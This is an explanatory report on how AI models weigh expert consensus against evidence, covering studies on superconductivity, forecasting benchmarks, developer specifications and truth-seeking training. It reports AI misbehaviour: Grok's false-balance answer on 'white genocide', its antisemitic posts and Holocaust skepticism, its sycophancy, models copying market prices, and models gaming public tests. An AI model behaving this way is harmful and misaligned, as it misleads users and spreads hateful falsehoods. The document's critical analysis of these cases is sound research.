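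*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an example of false balance from May 2025. A user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether a report about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok instead replied that the claim of "white genocide" in South Africa was "highly debated". It mentioned groups that report high murder rates among white farmers, then courts and officials who had called the claim "imagined". There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organized killings of white farmers, and experts reject the word "genocide". xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. A grader who checked only whether an answer covered both sides would have rated Grok's answer highly.

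The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a medical example of false certainty. A user gets dizzy after standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. One unacceptable answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing). The acceptable answer gives this as the typical explanation, but adds that dizziness has many possible causes and that the user should see a doctor if it is severe or frequent.

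The Brier score, described earlier, penalizes false balance and false certainty equally. On average, stating the wrong probability adds the square of the error to the penalty. Giving 50% to a claim that deserves 95% therefore adds 0.45², or about 0.20, and so does giving 95% to a claim that deserves 50%. But the practical harms can be very different. False balance about a vaccine might persuade someone not to take it, while false certainty about stomach acid helped keep doctors from looking for bacteria.

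### Six systems on high-temperature superconductivity

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. In ordinary superconductors such as lead, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, which can move without resistance. In 1986, physicists discovered superconductivity at unexpectedly high temperatures in cuprates, a class of copper-containing ceramics. The highest temperature at which a cuprate is now known to superconduct is about −140°C, which the standard theory based on vibrations cannot explain.

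In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues tested six AI systems' knowledge of cuprates. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions, some with agreed answers and some on which the field is divided. Four of the systems (ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5) could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built, worked from 1,726 experimental papers, most of them cited in 15 review articles. Nine specialists graded the answers as good, OK or bad for balance, completeness, brevity and evidence, without knowing which system had written them.

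NotebookLM scored higher than the web-based systems for balance, completeness and evidence. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) lists NotebookLM, Gemini and the custom system as the top three for balance. Guo and colleagues attribute the better answers to the selected papers, but they had also told NotebookLM to summarize the major points of view. That instruction could have raised its score for balance regardless of the papers it used. The specialists thought NotebookLM sometimes went too far in presenting competing views.

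All six systems gave satisfactory answers when asked for the concentration of charge carriers at which one cuprate's electronic structure changes shape. They had more trouble assembling evidence. When asked what supports the idea of a quantum critical point, a proposed transition at absolute zero that might explain some of the cuprates' strange behavior, the systems at best covered only a few of the ten lines of evidence the specialists listed. They missed relevant papers that did not mention quantum critical points, even when those papers were in the collection. A specialist would have recognized the papers' relevance from the measurements.

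The systems also showed false certainty. They cited early evidence that electrons in some cuprates pair in the same way in every direction, without mentioning later papers in the same collection that revised this conclusion. The web-based systems sometimes repeated speculative theories without caveats. Guo and colleagues report that models confused speculation with consensus, and warn that the models' authoritative tone could mislead people outside the field.

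The systems could not really judge the experiments because they could not analyze the graphs. For example, the specialists asked how large the vortices (small whirlpools of current that form in a magnetic field) are in these materials. They wanted the answer to use a published image whose scale shows a diameter of about 100 ångströms, or 10 billionths of a meter. Neither of the two systems that displayed images found it. Both relied on what authors had written about their data. A system that must rely on authors' descriptions of their graphs is still deferring to them, even if it cites an experiment for every claim.

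The team collected these answers in December 2024, and models have improved greatly since. The study is therefore more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes to look for than for estimating how often current models make them.

### A map of opinion in 18,000 papers

Models can also help measure how divided a field is. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, began with about 180,000 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms. GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive), using about 25 examples that specialists prepared. It gave at least one score above 0 to 5,446 papers.

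Three mechanisms came up most often: the atomic vibrations of the standard theory, magnetic fluctuations in which neighboring electrons tend to point in opposite directions, and the electrons' direct effects on one another. Opinion varied by material and changed over time. Vibrations were the dominant explanation until the cuprates were discovered. Support then spread across several competing mechanisms. An overall total would hide these differences and mostly reflect the cuprates, which have the most papers.

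The researchers checked the scores on 50 papers by rewording the prompts, changing the temperature and substituting other OpenAI models. The ranking of the mechanisms mostly stayed the same, and the choice of model made the largest difference. This shows the method is fairly consistent, but models from one company could all misread a paper in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to give more weight to influential papers and newer methods. They multiplied each score by the paper's number of citations and by the average, over the methods it used, of

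*e*^(−0.05 × years since the method was introduced)

Under this formula, a paper with 1,000 citations counts 100 times as much as one with 10, and a method from 2016 counts about 4.5 times as much as one from 1986. The formula doesn't measure how well a method distinguishes between the theories. Some newer methods do this better, but an old method that could rule out a theory would count for less than a new one that couldn't.

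Atomic vibrations are the accepted explanation for pure elements such as lead, yet the weighting shifted support toward other mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues think the weighting may have picked up emerging reinterpretations, but it may also have introduced an error. Settled cases like this one are a good place to check for such errors.

The researchers do not claim that their map can show which theory is right. The map does not distinguish supportive citations from critical ones, or fully separate findings from authors' interpretations. They add that complete consensus is hard to reach even among themselves.

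### What a split among experts implies

Suppose 60 of 100 specialists favor theory A and 40 favor theory B. Exactly one theory is right, and both seemed equally likely before anyone gave an opinion. The split alone doesn't justify a model's giving A a 60% chance.

When 60 specialists favor A and 40 favor B, the split can justify near certainty in A or no preference, depending on how they formed their opinions. If they judged independently and each had a 60% chance of being right, each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The 40 opinions for B cancel out 40 of those for A, and the remaining 20 give odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favor of A. If everyone on each side is instead repeating the founder of their school, and the two founders are equally reliable, the odds are even.

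A model should report what specialists think separately from its own judgment of which side has the better case. "Most physicists favor A, but the debate continues" may be an accurate report, but a model can write it without understanding any of the experiments. Researchers can check such a report by surveying physicists, but they can check the model's judgment only if the question is later settled or if they test the model on invented topics for which they have chosen the answer.

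The two-signal experiments described earlier could show whether a model separates its report of how experts are divided from its own judgment. Researchers would first move some specialists from one side to the other while leaving the experimental evidence unchanged, which should change the reported split more than the model's judgment. They would then add a decisive experiment that few specialists have read, which should change the judgment substantially but leave the reported split almost the same.

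### Developers' and governments' rules

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy count as "epistemic cowardice" and violate the document's standard of honesty. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies".

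Much depends on what counts as a good reason to disagree with experts. A model that overrates its own judgment will too often disagree without one, like the overconfident outsider described earlier. Letting a model disagree is therefore much safer if it is well calibrated.

Anthropic asks Claude to generally not volunteer political opinions, and to try to represent several perspectives on political and social topics where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Anthropic points out that Claude talks to a great many people, so nudging them toward its views could make their opinions more alike. Agreement produced this way would add no evidence beyond Claude's answer.

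It also calls for caution in acting on unusual conclusions, partly because a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion. Claude may conclude that an official body is wrong and say so, but it should strongly prefer conventional behavior and normally raise concerns instead of taking drastic action.

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

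An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec grouped several principles under the heading "Seek the truth together". One was to "assume an objective point of view", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists among the principles that users could override. When specialists disagree, a model could follow this principle either by describing both positions or by concluding that one has the better evidence. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the old and new versions similar in substance. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

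In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. To count as truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, as a good answer about cuprates would. The principle doesn't mention expert consensus, so a model could satisfy it either by deferring to reliable experts or by weighing the evidence. A truth-seeking model might also have to contradict official bodies, including the government that buys it.

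Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behavior. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall for compliance. These scores combine many rules, so a model could do well overall and still handle disputed questions badly.

### Grok's instruction on politically incorrect claims

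In June 2025, Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* describes his plan for a new version of Grok to rewrite that corpus, adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI, which had promoted Grok as a tool for "maximum truth-seeking", would then retrain Grok on the result.

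Concern about errors in training text is reasonable, since models do learn mistakes that appear in many sources. But Grok could delete only the errors it detected. If it also mistook a true claim for an error and changed it, the new mistake could appear throughout its new training text, with little left to contradict it.

Musk also asked users of X, his social network, for training examples that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek reports replies claiming that exposure to secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. People reject some claims because they are uncomfortable and others because they are false. Suppose 10% of the true claims on some subject and 30% of the false ones are politically incorrect. Learning that a claim is politically incorrect then has a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 30, or one-third,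 so it makes the claim less likely to be true.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments about people with Jewish surnames and named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI temporarily took Grok offline.

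Grok's posts defied mainstream opinion but show no sign of independent judgment. Grok weighed no evidence in them and borrowed a phrase from an antisemitic meme. An instruction to be politically incorrect may lead a model to imitate people who pride themselves on being so, much as training on ancient astronomy led Qwen to write like an ancient astronomer. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", which is closer to sycophancy than to independence.

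Grok had also shown blanket skepticism in May, when it wrote that it was skeptical that around 6 million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The same is true of almost any historical statistic, so it is no particular reason to doubt this one. Historians base the 6 million figure on extensive primary evidence, including Nazi records and population data.

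A better sign of independent judgment is how often a model is right when it disagrees with experts. In the earlier test of 1,000 questions, the contrarian model disagrees with the experts every time and is right in 5% of cases. The model that judges the evidence alone disagrees 140 times and is right in 45 of them (32%). It is still wrong in most of its disagreements because the experts are so reliable.

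The Grok episode was not a controlled experiment. Musk had just announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly, so the company may have changed more than these instructions, and the posts that drew attention were the worst ones. To measure the effect of the instruction about politically incorrect claims, researchers could run the same model with and without it on questions that experts get right and questions they get wrong. If the instruction encourages independent judgment, the model should catch more of the experts' mistakes without making many new ones.

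## Forecasting, and training models to seek the truth

When a model disagrees with a consensus, forecasting is one of the few ways to find out which was right, because no training text contains the answer yet. Prediction markets like Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections, often provide a consensus forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 70 cents, the traders collectively give that candidate about a 70% chance.

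A market price is not quite expert consensus, since anyone can trade, but a model can defer to it in the same way.

### Copying the market price

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, begin with a market that gives a 70% chance of an interest rate cut at the next Federal Reserve meeting and a language model that gives 55%. Imagine a second model that reads the market price and repeats it. The two models would score as follows:

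| | Rates are cut | Rates are not cut | Average if the true chance is 70% | Average if the true chance is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the market (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Departs from it (55%) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The copying model always gets the market's score. The model that said 55% does better on average only if the true chance of a cut is below 62.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. The result of one meeting can't show which forecast was better, because 55% scores better whenever rates are not cut, even if 70% was the right forecast. Since market prices are usually accurate, a model can get a very good score over many questions by copying them.

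*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore proposes measuring a model's edge over the human crowd. But *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, points out that this can't change the ranking of models that answer the same questions. Calculating the edge subtracts the market's score from every model's score, so the gaps between the models stay the same. The edge does give the scale a useful zero, because a model that copies the market price has an edge of exactly 0.

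### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The best-known test of this kind is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 new yes-or-no questions. Half come from markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise over the next year. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in fall 2025 the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.081.

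Models have since caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. In a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was only 0.26 points, which could easily be luck, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

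Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the old human data as a caveat and has planned a new round.

A more important objection for the question of deference is that many systems can see the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had mostly copied the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

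*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price and found that 442 scored significantly worse. None scored significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. Both beat the price on a significance test without that correction, which may be fairer to them because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. The comparison slightly disadvantages every entry because ForecastBench scores forecasts against a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. A model that copied the price in its prompt exactly would therefore score slightly worse than the market.

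ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once without the price and once with it. The figures Dominus reports convert to Brier scores of about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the models typically made their forecasts less accurate when they departed from the price.

The score of 0.235 is barely better than always saying 50%, but it isn't good evidence that models weigh evidence badly. ForecastBench gives these models no access to news, so the price was their only information about recent events. An otherwise well-informed person who had read no news for a year would also forecast much better after seeing the price.

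A fairer test lets the model search for evidence as well as see the market price. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that does both and compared it with a simple rule that submits the market price on market questions and a historical average on questions generated from data. On 200 market questions, the agent's Brier score was about 0.026 and the rule's was 0.034, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent was clearly better only on the questions generated from data, which had no market price.

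Murphy's agent keeps a running probability as it searches, along with a list of evidence for and against. This record clearly improved the market forecasts of two Gemini models, but not those of GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why, though the record also made each Gemini model's repeated forecasts more consistent.

### Whether models add information to the price

A model can be less accurate than the market and still know something that the market doesn't. Take all the questions on which the market says 70% and a model says 55%, and suppose that 65% of the events happen. The market is off by 5 points and the model by 10, so the market is the better forecaster. But the best forecast is 65%, which is the market's forecast moved one-third of the way toward the model's:

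combined forecast = market + *λ* × (model − market)

Here *λ* is one-third. It should be 0 when the model's disagreements with the market are unrelated to the market's errors. For a model that copies the price, the difference in brackets is always 0, so the combined forecast equals the market's.

Tiwari and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this formula on 4,974 questions that already had answers. They combined the forecasts of four open models with an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical program. The models saw the question but not the outside forecast. The best model alone scored 0.0946, worse than the outside forecasts' 0.0757. The combination scored 0.0732, about 3% better than the outside forecasts alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes the same pattern with a much stronger system. That system was less accurate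 than the consensus of busy markets, but combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone.

Tiwari and colleagues found the largest improvement where few people had made forecasts. The models' combined weight in the formula was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The gain was close to zero on Polymarket. Prices in busy markets probably already reflect most of the information the models have.

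When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast, the models added about half as much value. Their forecasts presumably moved toward it, so their disagreements with it carried less information of their own. A model's second opinion is therefore likely to be more useful if the model hasn't seen the first. However, the models were forecasting events that had already happened, and some outcomes may have been in their training data. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

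*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It compares predictions based on the market price alone with predictions based on both the price and a model's forecast. Adding the model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by a factor of only about 1.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. The factor for superforecasters was about 1.09, but that estimate is much less certain because it comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round.

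These results can be reconciled. The preprint measured each model separately, most of them with only basic prompts, while Tiwari and colleagues pooled four models and learned different weights for different sources. The preprint also found that systems that do their own research added somewhat more than the others, though it calls this signal fragile. Models seem to add a little to a market price when they have evidence traders have missed, and almost nothing when they have only the question.

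Good Judgment summarizes a related Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions. An AI system did as well as the market, but according to its explanation for one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters did better on the September 2025 meeting by giving a rate cut a 100% chance when the market's probability was in the low 90s. A single success like this is weak evidence of better judgment. If the market's probability was 92%, the cut was only 1.09 times as probable under the superforecasters' forecast as under the market's.

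### Seven failures to seek the truth

Forecasts can be scored against outcomes, but many important questions never have a clear outcome. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the post that introduced the chatbot of 1543, therefore lists seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth and tries to measure each one.

Three of the failures concern the quality of an answer. A model may cover confusion about a concept with technical detail. It may give too much weight to being acceptable, for example by not naming relevant differences between men and women when asked to design a sport in which both would do equally well. Or it may repeat common wisdom, applying familiar ideas to a problem whether or not they fit, which is the failure closest to deference. A language model assesses all three by judging answers after a staged debate, and its agreement with human raters, as reported earlier,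 is moderate.

The fourth failure is confirmation bias, which *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* measures with the martingale property. The fifth is sycophancy that begins while the model is still reasoning. In the test, a user supports a false answer that is easy to justify, but gives no reason. The models then became less likely to mention the better arguments on the other side, which are harder to think of. The post acknowledges that a model might have considered those arguments without writing them down.

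The sixth failure is inconsistency. To measure it, a separate model reads a model's answers to some questions and tries to predict its answers to others. More accurate predictions mean the answers are more consistent. Models that scored well on this also tended to rank highly on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. But a model can be consistent while deferring completely to experts. One that accepted every position in a 1984 medical textbook would be very consistent but wrong about the cause of ulcers. A high LMArena rank is also weak evidence that a model's beliefs are true.

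The seventh failure is writing so vaguely that nothing could prove the answer wrong. The proposed measure tested whether giving an answer to another model helped that model predict outside facts, such as web search results. This measure failed because different predicting models disagreed about which answers were useful, and the scores did not correlate with the LMArena rankings.

The measures are available as software called TruthSeekingGym, which *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* describes as an early beta. Researchers can use it to compare ways of answering, such as having a model debate itself, on questions about forecasting, research and other subjects. It can also train models, using the same scores as rewards.

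### Three ways to improve a model

The first intervention makes a model's answers more consistent without changing its weights or using correct answers. The model answers a set of questions, then answers each one again with its other answers in the prompt as examples, and repeats the process. This reduced the model's tendency to favor acceptable answers, and more rounds seemed to reduce it further. One risk is that a model whose first answers mostly follow a mistaken consensus may change its other answers to match.

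The second intervention rewards a model for covering the considerations in a human's answer. If a person's essay on a policy contains five considerations and the model mentions four of them, its reward is 0.8. The reward doesn't fall if the model adds its own ideas or reaches a different conclusion. Training directly on human answers, by contrast, teaches the model to omit whatever the person overlooked.

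The training questions came from an online debating forum, old books and recent scientific papers, and the model did very well on them. It also improved a great deal on other subjects and measures, mainly because it learned to use much longer reasoning. Without any training on forecasts, it began to organize its answers like forecasting reports, with probabilities. But the reward favors covering many considerations over judging which are important. A model that listed forty considerations, including the person's five, would earn full marks without identifying which ones mattered. According to the post, the training mainly improved brainstorming, with no obvious improvement in the average quality of judgment.

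The third intervention is reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, with the Brier score as the reward. On new forecasting questions, it worked better than training the model to imitate good answers or giving it examples in the prompt. The model's probabilities became better calibrated, and it also got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. These are separate improvements, because a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated if 30% of the events happen, but can't tell one event from another. Outside forecasting, the trained model also gave somewhat less weight to being acceptable.

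Rewarding forecasts by Brier score doesn't prevent deference, because a model that can find the market price will earn a good reward by copying it. Rewarding the model for how much it outscores the market would hardly help, because subtracting the market's score shifts the reward for every answer to a question by the same amount and leaves the best answer unchanged. Developers who want a model to learn to weigh evidence would do better to hide the price during training.

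The researchers got a poor result when they trained a model with the second intervention, which rewards coverage, and then with the third, which rewards a good Brier score. The two seem complementary, since one teaches a model to find considerations and the other teaches it to turn them into a judgment. The post calls their incompatibility surprising and recommends choosing between them according to what the model is for. One possible explanation is that coverage training fills the reasoning with minor points, and a single score at the end gives the model little help in learning which of them to ignore. The post describes only this order of training, so using both rewards at once might still work. It also says the whole study is meant to set the stage for further work and "shouldn't be seen as conclusive".

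### One skill or several

In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, training a model on one measure had no effect on its other scores or made them worse about half the time, which suggests that weighing evidence is not a single skill. Training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate. Only two cases showed substantial transfer between measures, each within a single subject. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models less confused about them, and training for accuracy on forecasts made the forecasts more consistent.

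The post also compared different system prompts on two tasks, forecasting events and reviewing academic papers. The prompt noticeably affected forecasts, with the average Brier score of eight models ranging from 0.215 to 0.235. Individual models ranged from 0.20 to 0.27, and the human crowd scored 0.15. But there was zero correlation between how well a prompt did on forecasting and how well it did on reviewing.

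A correlation of zero between two tests can also mean that the tests are noisy. Random error shrinks a correlation according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that repeating the test would give the same ranking. If the true correlation were 0.8 and both tests had a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.24, which a small study could easily miss. Prompts that differ by only 0.02 in Brier score are hard to rank reliably, and decisions about academic papers are noisy too.

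Comparing models instead of prompts would raise the opposite problem. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, including arithmetic and translation, so a model that forecasts well will probably also review papers well. This wouldn't show that both tasks depend on a single skill of weighing evidence. To test for that, researchers would have to compare models of similar general ability, or train one model on a single task and measure what else improves.

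Other training experiments suggest that finding relevant evidence, judging its quality, combining it and reporting the result regardless of the audience are separate skills, and that a model can be better at some than others. Bayesian teaching carried over from flights to shopping, but both tasks involved inferring a person's preferences. Models trained to handle withdrawn evidence on one task improved only slightly on others. Models have also recognized impossible statistics when asked to review them but relied on them in conversation, and telling them to check tended to make them indiscriminately skeptical.

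Even forecasting may not be one skill. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that it is unclear how far this extends to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. If models and people both underestimate progress, comparing their forecasts will not reveal the error.

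### Measuring judgment without training to the test

Whether these skills transfer matters for a plan that Lukas Finnveden set out in a 2024 essay for Forethought, a research organization. He argues that AI will eventually do much of the work of finding out what is true, and that poor judgment about AI is dangerous. He writes that his estimate of the risk of AI taking over would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. He also suspects it would be better if AI's ability to understand the world were strong compared with its ability to build technology, because new technologies can cause accidents or be misused. But building technology usually provides better feedback, as when a program fails its tests. Good tests of understanding could direct more effort toward improving it.

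Forecasts more than a year ahead provide almost no feedback to train on. Finnveden suggests that researchers use forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of argument lead to accurate predictions, then teach models to use them in longer forecasts. He wants people to be able to understand the lessons, such as how far to trust arguments from analogy, so that they can judge whether the lessons still apply. The plan depends on lessons transferring from short time spans to longer ones. The truth-seeking study looked for transfer between subjects and mostly failed to find it.

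Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public "epistemic virtue evals", with rankings that journalists and users could consult. One eval, a flip test, would present the same scenario twice, changing only which company or ideology holds a position, to see whether the model favors its own developer. Another would change only the user's views. Others would measure calibration, penalize hedging that obscures what a model is committed to, and check every claim a careful reader might take from an answer, a standard Forethought calls "pedantic mode".

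A model that always deferred to experts could pass nearly all of the proposed tests. It would give the same answer whichever company held the position and whatever the user believed, and it could be well calibrated if it knew how often experts in each field are right. The tests would detect bias and sycophancy, but to detect deference they need cases where expert consensus differs from what the evidence supports.

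Developers also have an incentive to train models for public tests. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. If a test contained fifty studies with small samples or missing control groups, a model could learn to look for those two flaws and still accept a trial with switched outcomes. TruthSeekingGym makes such training easy because it uses the same scores for evaluation and reward. Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular test but also harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Keeping some questions private, and repeating a few of them each year, would reduce both problems.

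Forecasting is less exposed to this problem, because new questions keep coming up and events later settle them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises more concern about conceptual research, where people may not be able to tell an idea that clarifies from one that is merely satisfying. A model rewarded for pleasing the judges of such research could become very persuasive without becoming more accurate, and the judges might mistake its rising scores for progress.
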